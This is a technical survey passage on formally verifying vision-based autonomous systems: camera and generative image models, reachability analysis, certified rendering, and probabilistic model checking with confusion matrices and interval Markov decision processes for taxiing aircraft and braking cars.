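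In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Habeeb, Deka and colleagues instead split the positions of a road-following drone in synthetic 3D scenes into image-invariant regions, within which the captured images are identical. The network needs to run only once per region, and its output is exact for every position there. The difficulty is the number of regions. Mitra and colleagues report that the method handled scenes with up to 800 triangle edges but took about an hour for the largest.

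*Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, 2024) introduced interval images, which cover many positions at once by storing a lowest and a highest colour for each pixel. If the proof fails, the algorithm refines the abstraction and tries again. Interval images scale much better but lose information. Suppose a white line one pixel wide can appear in any of three neighbouring pixels as the drone shifts sideways, so the camera can take three different images. The interval image permits any shade in each of the three pixels, so it also includes images with no line and images with a line three pixels wide. The controller may react to these extra images in ways it never would in the scene.

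### A generator trained on camera images

Geometry can describe runway edges, but nobody has a formula for skid marks or worn paint. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues therefore trained a network to produce the images. Their system was a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second with a camera on its wing. They collected 10,000 images from a 200-metre stretch of runway and reduced each to 8 × 16 grey pixels.

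Katz and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from the training data. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's offset from the centre line, its heading, and two latent variables, which let it produce different images of the same state. The latent variables were meant to capture changes along the runway, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. They then trained a simpler generator, with four layers of 256 units, to imitate the first and connected it to the perception network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, few enough for existing verification tools to handle.

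The verifier divided the offsets and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, it computed the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all latent values, then marked every cell that the aircraft could reach in the next step. The aircraft provably stays on the runway if it starts anywhere on it with a reasonably small heading error. If it starts within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, the reachable set shrinks to a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and then stops changing. Because that region is invariant, the guarantee has no time limit. The analysis was inconclusive when the aircraft was near the runway's edge and pointing outwards.

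These results hold for images that the generator can produce. To measure how well those images cover the training images, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the generated image closest to each training image. They defined recall as the fraction of training images that have a generated image within a chosen distance. Using this measure, they found and rejected a generator that had learned to draw only the gaps between the centre-line dashes. They also narrowed the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 because the outermost values often produced unrealistic artefacts. This made the proof easier because it had to cover fewer images, but recall hardly fell.

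Errors also build up when a verifier handles each time step separately. According to Mitra and colleagues, later work reduced this build-up either by joining several steps of the generator, controller and dynamics into one large network or by analysing the motion in continuous time, as in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024).

### Pixels that move together

Linear bounds keep some of the information that an interval image loses. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, bound each pixel's brightness by linear functions $a\mu + b$, where $\mu$ is a quantity such as the angle of a robot arm. Since all pixels depend on the same $\mu$, the bounds can rule out combinations of brightness values that no single $\mu$ could produce.

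The method divides a scene into parts that move differently. In Acrobot, a standard simulated task with two linked arms, the first arm rotates about a fixed point and the second rotates about the end of the first. The verifier bounds the pixels of each arm separately, blends them into one image, and passes the bounds through the controller and the dynamics.

Estornell and colleagues tested controllers with six fully connected layers on three simulated tasks. Bounding the images took from 0.12 seconds for a pendulum at 10 × 10 pixels to 26.2 seconds for Acrobot at 100 × 100 in colour. The reachable sets became looser with every step. They also tended to be looser at higher resolutions, but each resolution had its own controller, so resolution may not be the only cause. The guarantee requires splitting the scene into parts with known motions, which is hard to do on a street, though easy in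 these simulators.

### From one box of states to the next

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, train a generator without latent variables, so each state has exactly one image. One of their systems is a car that brakes for a stopped vehicle in the CARLA simulator. With distance $d$, speed $v$ and brake command $u$ between 0 and 1, it moves according to

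$$d' = d - 0.1\,v, \qquad v' = \max\big(0,\; v - 0.1\,(k u + a_0)\big).$$

The following step uses $k = 9$, $a_0 = 0.4$ and invented bounds on the brake command.

1. **States to images.** The verifier starts with a box of states, say $d$ from 7.0 to 7.1 metres and $v$ from 6.0 to 6.1 metres per second. The generator turns a state into an image of 96 × 96 pixels, and the verifier bounds all 9,216 pixels over the whole box.
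2. **Images to actions.** The verifier passes these bounds through the controller, which has two convolutional and two dense layers. Suppose it finds that $u$ lies between 0.50 and 0.56.
3. **Actions to states.** The smallest new distance is $7.0 - 0.61 = 6.39$ metres and the largest is $7.1 - 0.60 = 6.50$. The new speed lies between $6.0 - 0.544 = 5.456$ and $6.1 - 0.49 = 5.61$ metres per second.
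4. **The next box.** These two ranges form the box for the next step, and the procedure repeats.

After 20 steps, the verifier uses all the boxes to check that the car never hits the vehicle and ends at most 3.5 metres from it.

The range of speeds has grown from 0.1 to 0.154 metres per second, partly because the bounds on $u$ are loose. When the input $x$ of a ReLU unit can be anywhere between −1 and 1, the verifier replaces $\max(x, 0)$ with the area between two straight lines. The upper line is $(x+1)/2$, so at $x = 0$ it allows an output of 0.5 although the real output is 0, and such errors add up over thousands of units. If the true commands lay between 0.52 and 0.54, the exact range of new speeds would be only 0.118 metres per second wide.

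The box adds further error because it includes states that cannot occur. At the corner where $d' = 6.39$ and $v' = 5.456$, the distance requires an earlier speed of 6.1, but the new speed requires one of 6.0. The next step still starts from a box that includes this corner and produces images for it.

Geng and colleagues measured how much of the excess width came from the two networks, the generator and the controller, and how much came from the dynamics. The networks caused 36% to 62% of it, depending on the system, when the starting boxes had sides of 1% of the full range, and 83% to 96% when the sides were 10%. Tighter verifiers help but are slower. For the braking car, the default tool bounded the requirement's margin to within 0.62 metres on average and took about 2 seconds per box. The tightest tool bounded it to within 0.21 metres but took about 150 seconds.

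### Splitting the boxes that matter

Smaller boxes give tighter bounds, but halving every side of a four-dimensional box turns it into 16 boxes. Geng and colleagues therefore cut one dimension at a time. If a statistical model fitted to 1,000 simulations predicts that a box contains both safe and unsafe starting states, they cut the box in the dimension where the predicted safety margin changes most. Otherwise, they try a cut in each dimension, simulate one run from the centre of each half, and keep the cut for which the controller's actions differ most between the two runs. The simulations only decide where to cut, so a wrong prediction wastes time but cannot make the proof unsound.

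This rule finds variables that matter later. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, a single image does not show the cart's speed, but the speed changes the images that follow. The table gives the share of starting states still undecided after a fixed time, with the same order of processing for both rules.

| System | Dimensions | Time limit (s) | Undecided, every side halved | Undecided, action-guided |
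|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 | 400 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 400 | 20.4% | 4.3% |
| CartPole | 4 | 800 | 21.9% | 8.2% |
| Braking car | 4 | 800 | 80.6% | 55.6% |

The decided states include those that provably violate the requirement, so the 91.8% for CartPole is not the share of safe states. The horizon is also short, since 20 steps last 2 seconds for the braking car and only 0.4 seconds for CartPole.

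From the same starting boxes, a GAN gave bounds on the safety margin between 1.9 and 69 times wider than those of the deterministic model. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the GAN's latent variables, which have no physical meaning and make the set of images far too large. This is a good argument when the state determines the image, as in their simulations. On the runway of Katz and colleagues, however, aircraft with the same offset and heading can have different views of the centre-line dashes. A model that draws only one image for each combination of offset and heading would be easier to verify partly because it leaves out real images.

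### Certified rendering of reconstructed scenes

Engineers can also reconstruct a scene from photographs and use the rendering program as the camera model. The reconstruction can be a Gaussian splat scene, which consists of many semi-transparent coloured blobs, or a neural radiance field, which is a network that returns the colour and opacity at any point in space. In *Abstract Rendering*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) compute sound bounds on the pixel values for both, over a continuous range of camera positions and angles.

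A major difficulty with splats is handling the order in which blobs cover each other. Take two white blobs with opacities 0.8 and 0.5 at depths $x$ and $x+1$, where $x$ lies between −1 and 1. Their depth ranges overlap, so a method that considers only the ranges must allow for either blob being in front. If it also bounds each term separately, the brightness can reach $0.8 + 0.5 \cdot 0.8 = 1.2$, which is brighter than white. Ji and colleagues instead compare the blobs in pairs. Since $x - (x+1) = -1$, the first blob is always in front, and the brightness is exactly $0.8 + 0.2 \cdot 0.5 = 0.9$.

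Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) had published an earlier version, also called *Abstract Rendering*, and compared it with interval images. On a scene with about 144,000 blobs, it took 105 seconds, while interval images took 26 minutes. Its bounds were equally tight for a small range of positions, but more than twice as wide for a range three times as large. It can also handle camera rotations, which the older method cannot.

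The later version scales to a million blobs and passes the bounded images to a perception network. The next table shows results for splat scenes, with the range of camera positions divided into small parts. A part counts as certified if the network provably gives an acceptable answer for every image taken from the positions in it.

| Network and object | Parts correct in sampled images | Parts certified | Hours |
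|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, aeroplane | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19.0 |
| Classifier, truck | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16.1 |
| Position estimator, aeroplane | 52.4% | 23.3% | 6.0 |
| Object detector, aeroplane | 81.5% | 51.4% | 7.0 |

When the samples are correct but the proof fails, either the bounds are too loose or the samples missed an error. None of these experiments is closed-loop, and Ji and colleagues leave certifying visual control to future work.

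### A wet runway and a dirty lens

Suppose sunlight on a wet runway creates a bright streak parallel to the centre line and 3 metres to its left. Katz and colleagues list other weather conditions and times of day as future work, so their generator probably cannot produce this streak. If the perception network mistakes it for the centre line, the aircraft follows the streak. It stays on the runway but does not converge to the centre, although the proof guarantees convergence. A diagonal streak could lead it onto the grass. The proof is correct but does not apply, because the camera took an image outside the model. The geometric camera of Santa Cruz and Shoukry has the same gap, because its images contain only two lines.

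High recall does not rule this out, because recall measures the distance only for collected images. A stain that turns four white pixels black moves an image a distance of 2 from the clean one. Engineers could notice this by photographing the runway through a dirty lens, but only if they think to test for dirt. Even when the distance is small, the network may react strongly to a few changed pixels. One remedy is to prove safety for every image within some distance of a generated one, although this makes the reachable sets looser. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their generator with noise in this way.

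Proponents of camera models can reply that the alternatives also depend on data. Santa Cruz and Shoukry object that others only test their abstractions of perception on samples, and this is a fair criticism of contracts and fitted sets. A camera model lets the verifier find network errors at states between the sampled ones. But the model has to reproduce the streak itself, whereas a contract only requires the resulting estimate to be harmless.

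Geng and colleagues argue, more convincingly, that the modelled image need not match the real one as long as the controller responds to both in the same way. They train their generator partly on this criterion. If the brake commands for the real and modelled images never differed by more than some $\delta$, a verifier could widen each range of commands by $\delta$, and the proof would then cover the real camera too. So far, they have only an average difference, 0.025 for the braking car. Because this is an average over clean images, it does not bound the difference when the lens is dirty. They say that their certificates do not yet transfer to the real system.

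Work on rendering has begun to bound the corresponding pixel error. *QuantileGS* (2026) derives conformal bounds on the colour errors of Gaussian splats in new views. A verifier could widen its pixel bounds accordingly, but bounds calibrated on photographs of a dry runway would still not cover the streak.

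## Turning detector error rates into Markov chains

A proof over all the images that a camera model can produce fails if the system is unsafe on even a one-in-a-million image, even if that risk would be acceptable. Calculating the risk requires probabilities, and developers usually have some already in the detector's confusion matrix, its table of error rates. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) shows how to turn this table into a Markov chain, a model that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A program called a probabilistic model checker then computes the probability that a run of the chain satisfies a temporal formula.

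### Adding up the labels that lead to the same action

In their example, a car drives along a row of cells towards a place where there is a pedestrian, some other object, or nothing. Whatever is there stays there for the whole run. If it is a pedestrian, the car must stop in the cell just before that place (the stop cell). Otherwise it must not stop there. At each step the detector reports one of the three classes, and the controller takes the report as true. After "pedestrian" it brakes so as to halt in the stop cell, after "object" it slows to one cell per step, and after "nothing" it speeds up. One of the confusion matrices in the study is:

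| Reported class | True class: pedestrian | True class: object | True class: nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The construction fixes the true class $x_e$ first, so each chain uses only one column. Let $C(y, x_e)$ be the entry for reported class $y$, and let $O(s, s')$ be the set of reports after which the controller takes the car from state $s$ to state $s'$. The probability of that transition is

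$$\Pr(s, s') = \sum_{y \in O(s,s')} C(y, x_e).$$

Suppose a pedestrian is present and the car is three cells before the stop cell, moving at two cells per step. At each step, the car moves by its current speed and can then change that speed by one.

1. The car moves two cells. Both "pedestrian" and "object" make it slow to speed 1, with a total probability of 10/15 + 2/15 = 12/15. After "nothing" it stays too fast and drives past the stop cell.
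2. The car moves one cell, into the stop cell. Only "pedestrian" makes it halt there, with probability 10/15.

The car therefore stops correctly with probability 12/15 × 10/15 ≈ 0.53. Mistaking the pedestrian for an object lowers the detector's accuracy in both steps, but it reduces the car's chance of stopping correctly only in the second.

The same calculation with the other two columns gives the probability of stopping for no reason. This is 13/15 × 2/15 ≈ 0.12 if there is an object and 5/15 × 3/15 ≈ 0.07 if there is nothing, so the requirement holds with probability 0.88 in the first case and 0.93 in the second. If we know how often each case occurs, we can take a weighted average of the three results.

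The run has to end when the car stops. Otherwise the detector would have to recognise the same pedestrian at every later step, and the probability of success would fall to zero. The worked calculation of Badithela and colleagues also ends there. Their car starts at speed 10 and must slow down at every step to stop in time, so it needs nine reports of "pedestrian" or "object" and then one of "pedestrian". The probability is $(12/15)^9 \times 10/15 \approx 0.089$. (The paper prints 0.895, apparently a misplaced decimal point.)

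They also varied the balance between the detector's recall, the share of real pedestrians it reports, and its precision, the share of its reports that are correct. Higher recall made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop for nothing. The specification forbids both failing to stop for a pedestrian and stopping needlessly, so maximising recall, the usual advice for safety, does not maximise the chance of satisfying the whole specification.

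Badithela and colleagues define the probability that the system satisfies the formula using the product of the probabilities of successive steps, and they prove that the chain gives the same probability. This theorem shows that the algorithm builds the chain correctly, but it leaves open whether a real detector's error probabilities can be multiplied in this way.

### Counting only the confusions that matter

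A single matrix for all distances hides differences that the car will meet one after another as it approaches. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter of Badithela's doctoral thesis, contains separate counts for each distance. The detector was PointPillars, which works on lidar (distance measurements by laser), and the data were 6,019 scans from nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives. The counts in that chapter give these shares of correctly detected objects:

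| Distance (m) | Pedestrians | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 64% | 90% |
| 11–20 | 66% | 86% |
| 21–30 | 62% | 77% |
| 31–40 | 60% | 69% |
| 41–50 | none in the data | 62% |
| All | 63% | 76% |

The average would be adequate for pedestrians, but for other objects it is too low near the car and too high far away. The algorithm can easily correct this by looking up the matrix for the car's current position at every step, since that position is part of the chain's state. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, found that at low speeds this correction roughly doubled the computed probability of satisfying the specification.

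In the second change, Badithela and colleagues label the matrix's rows and columns with sets of atomic propositions, such as "there is a pedestrian" and "there is an obstacle", instead of object classes. Suppose there are five pedestrians at a crossing and the detector finds three. A matrix of object classes records two misses, although the car will stop just as it would for five. With propositions, each image counts once per distance range, and the matrix records no misses. The propositions should match the distinctions that the planner makes. In their example, the planner treats all vehicles and static objects alike, so mistaking a car for a traffic cone is not an error.

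Proposition labels also remove the assumption that detections are independent. With object classes, the method multiplies the detection probabilities of all objects in the scene. If the detector finds each pedestrian with probability 0.6, this gives a 0.94 probability that it finds at least one of three. But the detector may miss all three if they are standing behind the same van. A proposition matrix counts how often the detector missed every pedestrian in a scene.

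The labels can also overstate the detector's performance. A lidar scans in all directions, so a detected pedestrian behind the car makes "there is a pedestrian within 10 metres" true even if the detector missed the one in front. The thesis chapter therefore divides each ring around the car into patches about as wide as a car and evaluates the propositions in each patch. Within 10 metres, the detector reported a pedestrian in 376 of 520 rings that contained only pedestrians (72%), but in 652 of 1,004 such patches (65%). The figure for individual pedestrians was 64%, so for this detector, grouping by patch removes most of the apparent gain from grouping by ring.

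Engineers can also run the calculation backwards to find how good a detector must be. In one example from the same chapter, the car had to stop for a pedestrian with probability at least $0.99(1 - 0.1d)$ when it started $d$ units away. The detection rate therefore had to be at least $1.02 - 0.063d$, and never below 0.6. At one unit, that is 96%. A detector that finds 64% of pedestrians would qualify only from about six units away, where the required probability of stopping is only 0.4. The relationship between detection rate and stopping probability comes from a line fitted below sampled results, so it is not a proof for every possible confusion matrix.

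### An aircraft on a taxiway

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to TaxiNet, a network Boeing developed for an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. The study divided the taxiway into five strips, each 3.2 metres wide, and the heading into "left", "straight" and "right", with boundaries at about 12 degrees.

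Boeing supplied 11,108 images. In 7,035 of them the aircraft pointed straight ahead, and TaxiNet classified 4,748 of these as "straight", 2,139 as "left" and 148 as "right". Dividing these counts by 7,035 gives 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021, which become probabilities in the chain. A second matrix gives the corresponding probabilities for position. If the aircraft is in the middle strip, the network places it there with probability 0.842, to the right with 0.148 and to the left with 0.010. Such probabilities form a probabilistic abstraction, which maps each true state to a distribution over estimates. Its size depends on the number of strips and headings, not on the size of the network.

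An aircraft that is centred and straight should not steer. The controller correctly keeps it straight if both estimates are right, which has probability 0.842 × 0.675 ≈ 0.568. It also keeps it straight if both estimates are wrong but cancel out. The estimate "right of the centre and pointing left" adds 0.148 × 0.304 ≈ 0.045, and another very small term brings the total to 0.614. The aircraft turns right with probability 0.266 and left with probability 0.121.

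Păsăreanu and colleagues computed the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, by moving more than 8 metres from the centre line, and the probability that it turns more than 35 degrees away from the taxiway's direction. They published both as curves over the length of the run. Working through their published model for the first three moves from the centre gives 0.009 for leaving the taxiway and 0.017 for turning too far. Almost all of the 0.009 comes from one sequence, in which the aircraft wrongly turns right (0.266), fails to correct this (0.199), and fails again in the outermost strip (0.172). This happens on the right because, according to the matrices, TaxiNet recognises 96% of left-pointing headings but only 52% of right-pointing ones. A developer could use this to decide which training images to collect.

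On an endless taxiway, the aircraft would eventually make one of these errors, so the results apply only to runs of a stated length. The PRISM model checker took less than 0.1 seconds to check the longest reported run. The study also computed confidence intervals for short runs and found that a run-time check on the network lowers both error probabilities.

The calculation is fast, but it relies on strong assumptions. The images must be independent samples of what the camera will see, and their distribution must not change. The chain also treats the position error and the heading error as independent, which Păsăreanu and colleagues describe as a simplification. Images that spoil both estimates would make some combinations of errors more common than the product of their individual probabilities.

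### One chain for each lighting condition

Watson and colleagues divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and straight, the network's most common output for dark images was "centred and pointing left", which it gave 621 times, compared with 499 for the correct state. A single matrix for all images therefore averages two very different sets of error rates.

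Their method builds a separate chain for each environment condition, this time with a joint matrix for position and heading. A scenario is a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, here 20. For each scenario, the method computes a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$. The entry $A(s,s')$ is the probability of ending in the safe state $s'$ after starting in $s$, and $b(s)$ is the probability of an error along the way. If scenario 1 comes before scenario 2, the combined error probabilities are

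$$b_1 + A_1 b_2.$$

A small example in the paper has two safe states. From the first, a scenario leads to an error with probability 0.2, back to the first state with probability 0.6, and to the second with probability 0.2. From the second, the error probability is 0.1. If the scenario occurs twice, a run that starts in the first state fails with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. The method does not require rebuilding the whole chain, so long sequences take hardly more time than short ones.

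The next table shows the results for the aircraft over two scenarios, or 40 steps. Either leaving the taxiway or turning too far counts as an error. At least 90% of runs start as the column describes, and the rest may start in the worst possible safe state.

| Lighting | Starts centred and straight | Starts on the far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.215 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.452 |
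| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.455 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.613 |
| Drawn again at every step | 0.307 | 0.399 |

The last row uses a single matrix for all images, which amounts to assuming that the lighting changes at random from one camera image to the next. No airport has such lighting. For a centred start, the single matrix overstates the risk of a bright run tenfold and greatly understates the risk of a dark run.

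The error probability can be bounded even when the order of the scenarios is unknown. Suppose a condition on the starting distribution guarantees an error probability of at most $\epsilon$ in every scenario, and the error-free runs end in a distribution that satisfies the same condition. Then the error probability after $k$ scenarios, in any order, is at most $1 - (1-\epsilon)^k$. For TaxiNet in any mixture of bright and dark, a search found such a condition with $\epsilon = 0.306$. The bound for five scenarios is then 0.84, too high to be of much use. In bright light alone, $\epsilon = 0.01$ works and the bound is 0.05.

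In a second study, Watson and colleagues used race track segments, rather than weather or light, as the scenarios for a simulated model car with lidar. From a centred start, four right turns had an error probability of 0.069 and four left turns 0.338. Any number of straight segments had an error probability of exactly zero. That zero is somewhat suspect, because a car that received arbitrary estimates could drive into a wall. The result therefore depends on the absence of dangerous estimates from the test data. With 1,000 observations per state, an estimate that occurs once in 400 cases can easily be absent.

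### Errors that come together

All these chains assume that once we know the true state, earlier reports tell us nothing more about the next one:

$$P(y_t \mid x_t,\, y_{t-1}, y_{t-2}, \ldots) = P(y_t \mid x_t).$$

A confusion matrix contains no evidence for this, since it would look the same if someone shuffled the images.

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and the car stops in time if it detects the pedestrian in at least one of three frames. If the misses are independent, the car fails to stop in time with probability $0.1^3 = 0.001$. If instead the lighting makes the pedestrian invisible throughout one run in ten, and the detector never misses otherwise, the confusion matrix is the same but the failure probability is 0.1. We can therefore conclude from the matrix alone only that the failure probability lies between 0, if no run has three misses, and 0.1.

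Correlation between misses can also raise the probability of success. If the car needed all three detections, it would succeed with probability 0.73 when misses are independent and 0.9 when they occur together. The earlier car, which had to slow down and then stop, also needs two suitable reports in a row. Its probability of success is 0.53 under independence, but could be anything from 0.47 to 0.67 without that assumption. So assuming independence is most dangerous where a system relies on repeated observations to make up for single errors, which is how most engineers would hope to use a camera that takes many images per second.

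Errors are likely to be correlated because a typical detector is deterministic. If the car and the scene stand still, it receives almost the same image and gives almost the same answer. The division into cells adds to the correlation. "Straight" covers all headings within about 12 degrees of the taxiway's direction, and the detector may report "right" every time for an aircraft that holds a heading of 11 degrees. The chain treats each report as a new random event. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the condition and the cell fully determine the distribution of estimates.

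Using a separate matrix for each condition fully solves the problem if the condition is the only common cause. In the example with the invisible pedestrian, the chain for good light gives a failure probability of 0 and the chain for bad light gives 1. If one run in ten has bad light, the weighted average is 0.1, which is correct. If nobody knows how common bad light is, each result is still valid for its own condition, and the operator can decide not to drive in bad light.

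In practice, a condition such as lighting explains only part of the correlation between misses. Suppose one run in ten is dark, and the detector misses 82% of frames in the dark and 2% in the light, which is again 10% overall. Separate chains give a failure probability of $0.1 \times 0.82^3 + 0.9 \times 0.02^3 \approx 0.055$. This is far more accurate than the 0.001 from a single chain, but it still assumes that misses within a dark run are independent. If the detector misses everyone in dark clothes on dark runs and nobody else on those runs, 82% of dark runs fail and the true probability is about 0.082. Adding a matrix for clothing would correct this, but only if someone had identified clothing as a relevant condition. Each split also leaves fewer images per matrix, which makes the estimated probabilities less certain.

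Another fix is to include the detector's last report in the chain's state, so that the miss rate can differ after a miss and after a detection. If the miss rate is 10% overall and 80% after a miss, the probability of three misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064. Estimating the rate after a miss requires labelled sequences instead of single images. nuScenes has 20-second scenes labelled twice a second, but none of these studies reports how often one miss follows another.

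Badithela and colleagues say their figures might be too pessimistic because real vehicles track objects, so a planner can still account for a pedestrian missed in one frame. They leave tracking to future work. Tracking should help a lot with scattered misses, but a tracker cannot follow a pedestrian whom the detector has never reported.

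## Interval models that allow for limited data

A Markov chain built from a confusion matrix treats the measured error rates as exact. Suppose a detector finds the obstacle in all 300 test frames taken between 20 and 22 metres. The chain then assigns zero probability to a miss at that distance. But a detector that misses one frame in 200 would also find the obstacle in all 300 frames 22% of the time, since $0.995^{300} \approx 0.22$.

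More data would close this gap, but it would not fix the problem that the chain uses a single error rate for each cell of the state space, when the real rate usually changes within the cell. Suppose detection falls steadily from 95% at 20 metres to 75% at 40 metres, and the chain treats this range as one cell. With more evenly spread images, the estimated detection rate gets closer to 85%. This is 10 points too high if the time step that decides whether the car stops always occurs near 40 metres.

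### A range for every transition

An interval Markov decision process allows for both gaps by giving each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value. As Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, define it, the model has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and two bounds $\check P \le \hat P$ for every transition. After action $a$ in state $s$, the next state may follow any distribution $p$ with

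$$\check P(s,a,s') \le p(s') \le \hat P(s,a,s') \ \text{ for every } s', \qquad \sum_{s'} p(s') = 1.$$

If engineers use the model to design a controller, the actions are the controller's options. If the controller already exists, the actions can represent anything else the model doesn't specify, such as the car's exact position within a cell. In that case, the model checker looks for the actions and probabilities that make the specification least likely to hold.

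It does this by working backwards. Let $V(s)$ be the lowest probability of staying safe from state $s$ over the remaining steps. With no steps left, $V$ is 1 in safe states and 0 in crashed ones. For each additional step, the checker computes

$$V_{\text{new}}(s) = \min_a \min_p \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s').$$

Suilen and colleagues describe a simple way to solve the inner minimisation. The checker sorts the possible next states from worst to best and assigns each its lower-bound probability. It then distributes the remaining probability in that order, raising each state to its upper bound before moving to the next.

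Take a detector that reports "pedestrian", "object" or "nothing" when a pedestrian is present:

| Report | Interval | Chance of staying safe afterwards | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15–0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Object | 0.10–0.20 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Pedestrian | 0.60–0.75 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.85, which leaves 0.15 to distribute. Adding 0.10 to "nothing" brings it to its upper bound, and the other 0.05 goes to "object". The safety probability is therefore $0.25 \cdot 0.10 + 0.15 \cdot 0.80 + 0.60 \cdot 0.95 = 0.715$. Sorting avoids a search through all the extreme distributions, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of next states. With 11 next states and intervals from 1/22 to 3/22, there are 2,772 extreme distributions.

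The checker can use different probabilities at every step, so the result also covers errors that depend on earlier errors, provided the error rate stays inside its interval whatever happened before. For example, an interval fitted around an overall miss rate of 10% does not cover a detector that misses 80% of the time after a miss.

When a run has no time limit, it matters whether an interval includes zero. If the detection probability lies between 0.001 and 1 at every step, the detector almost surely reports the obstacle eventually. If it lies between 0 and 1, in the worst case the detector never reports anything. Suilen and colleagues exclude intervals that include zero from their definition, although such intervals easily arise from data. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, show that the standard automata for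 ordinary Markov decision processes also work for interval models without such intervals. If a model does contain them, verification resembles a game against an opponent and requires a more restrictive kind of automaton. This difficulty doesn't arise in the braking car example because all the car's runs end within a bounded number of steps.

### From counts to intervals

Cleaveland and colleagues build the intervals for the braking car's detector from labelled data. They divide the states into bins, count the detections in each, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each bin, which is a confidence interval for the rate of a yes-or-no event. If the detector misses the obstacle in $k$ of $n$ frames, the upper end is the miss rate at which $k$ or fewer misses would have probability $\alpha/2$. The lower end is the rate at which $k$ or more misses would have that probability, or zero if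 $k = 0$.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, also chose Clopper–Pearson intervals over the narrower Wilson intervals, because a Clopper–Pearson interval reaches its stated confidence for every sample size and every true rate. Wilson intervals can fall short, especially for rates near 0 or 1, where a good detector's rates lie.

If a detector has no misses in 300 frames, a one-sided 95% upper bound on its miss rate is the $p$ that solves $(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$. This gives $p \approx 0.0099$, or about 1%.

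With 20 bins, however, an average of one in 20 separate 95% bounds could be wrong. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore divide the permitted error $\alpha$ by the number of bins. By the union bound, all the intervals together are correct with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For the 300 frames, the equation becomes $(1-p)^{300} = 0.05/20 = 0.0025$, and $p$ rises to about 2%. (A two-sided interval gives 2.2%, because half of the permitted error goes to the lower end.) Dividing the permitted error by 20 only doubles the bound, because the bound depends on the logarithm of that error.

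One interval per bin is enough here because the detector outputs a single bit, so the detection rate determines the miss rate. With more possible outputs, each needs its own interval. Scarbro and Mangal divide the error budget over all pairs of a true state and an output, of which there are 256 in their model of the TaxiNet aircraft. They point out that this is stricter than necessary, because the rates for one state come from the same images and must add up to 1.

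The calculation also requires independent frames. Three hundred consecutive frames from one approach to the obstacle contain much less information than 300 frames from separate approaches, and an interval calculated as if they were independent is too narrow.

### Widening the intervals for variation within a bin

A Clopper–Pearson interval covers the average rate in a bin, for the mix of states in the data. In closed loop, the car may reach a different mix. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore fit a logistic curve to the detections,

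$$q(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bd)}},$$

written here for a detector whose performance depends only on the distance $d$. They then enlarge each bin's interval by the amount the curve varies within that bin. The reasoning is that a bin's average lies between its lowest and highest rates, so no single rate can differ from the average by more than the gap between those two.

Suppose the detector finds the obstacle in 270 of 300 frames. With the error budget split over 20 bins, the interval runs from roughly 84% to 95%. If the curve falls by 2 percentage points across the bin, widening both ends by that much gives roughly 82% to 97%.

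Bin width affects the two parts of the interval in opposite ways. Narrower bins widen the confidence interval because each contains fewer frames and the error budget is split among more bins. In wider bins, the detection rate varies more. The next table shows a bin in the middle of a range over which the detection rate falls steadily from 90% to 50%. It assumes 6,000 frames spread evenly over that range and uses a normal approximation.

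| Bins | Frames per bin | Sampling error (± points) | Variation within the bin (± points) | Total (± points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,200 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 11.4 |
| 10 | 600 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 300 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 80 | 75 | 18.1 | 0.5 | 18.6 |

About ten bins are best here. Four times as much data would halve the sampling error for a given number of bins, so narrower bins would then be better.

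### The theorem and the braking experiments

Let $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max}$ be the lowest and highest probabilities with which the interval model satisfies a specification $\varphi$. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that their model is conservative with a probability that the user chooses:

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\big[\, p_{\min} \le \Pr(\text{the system satisfies } \varphi) \le p_{\max} \,\big] \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

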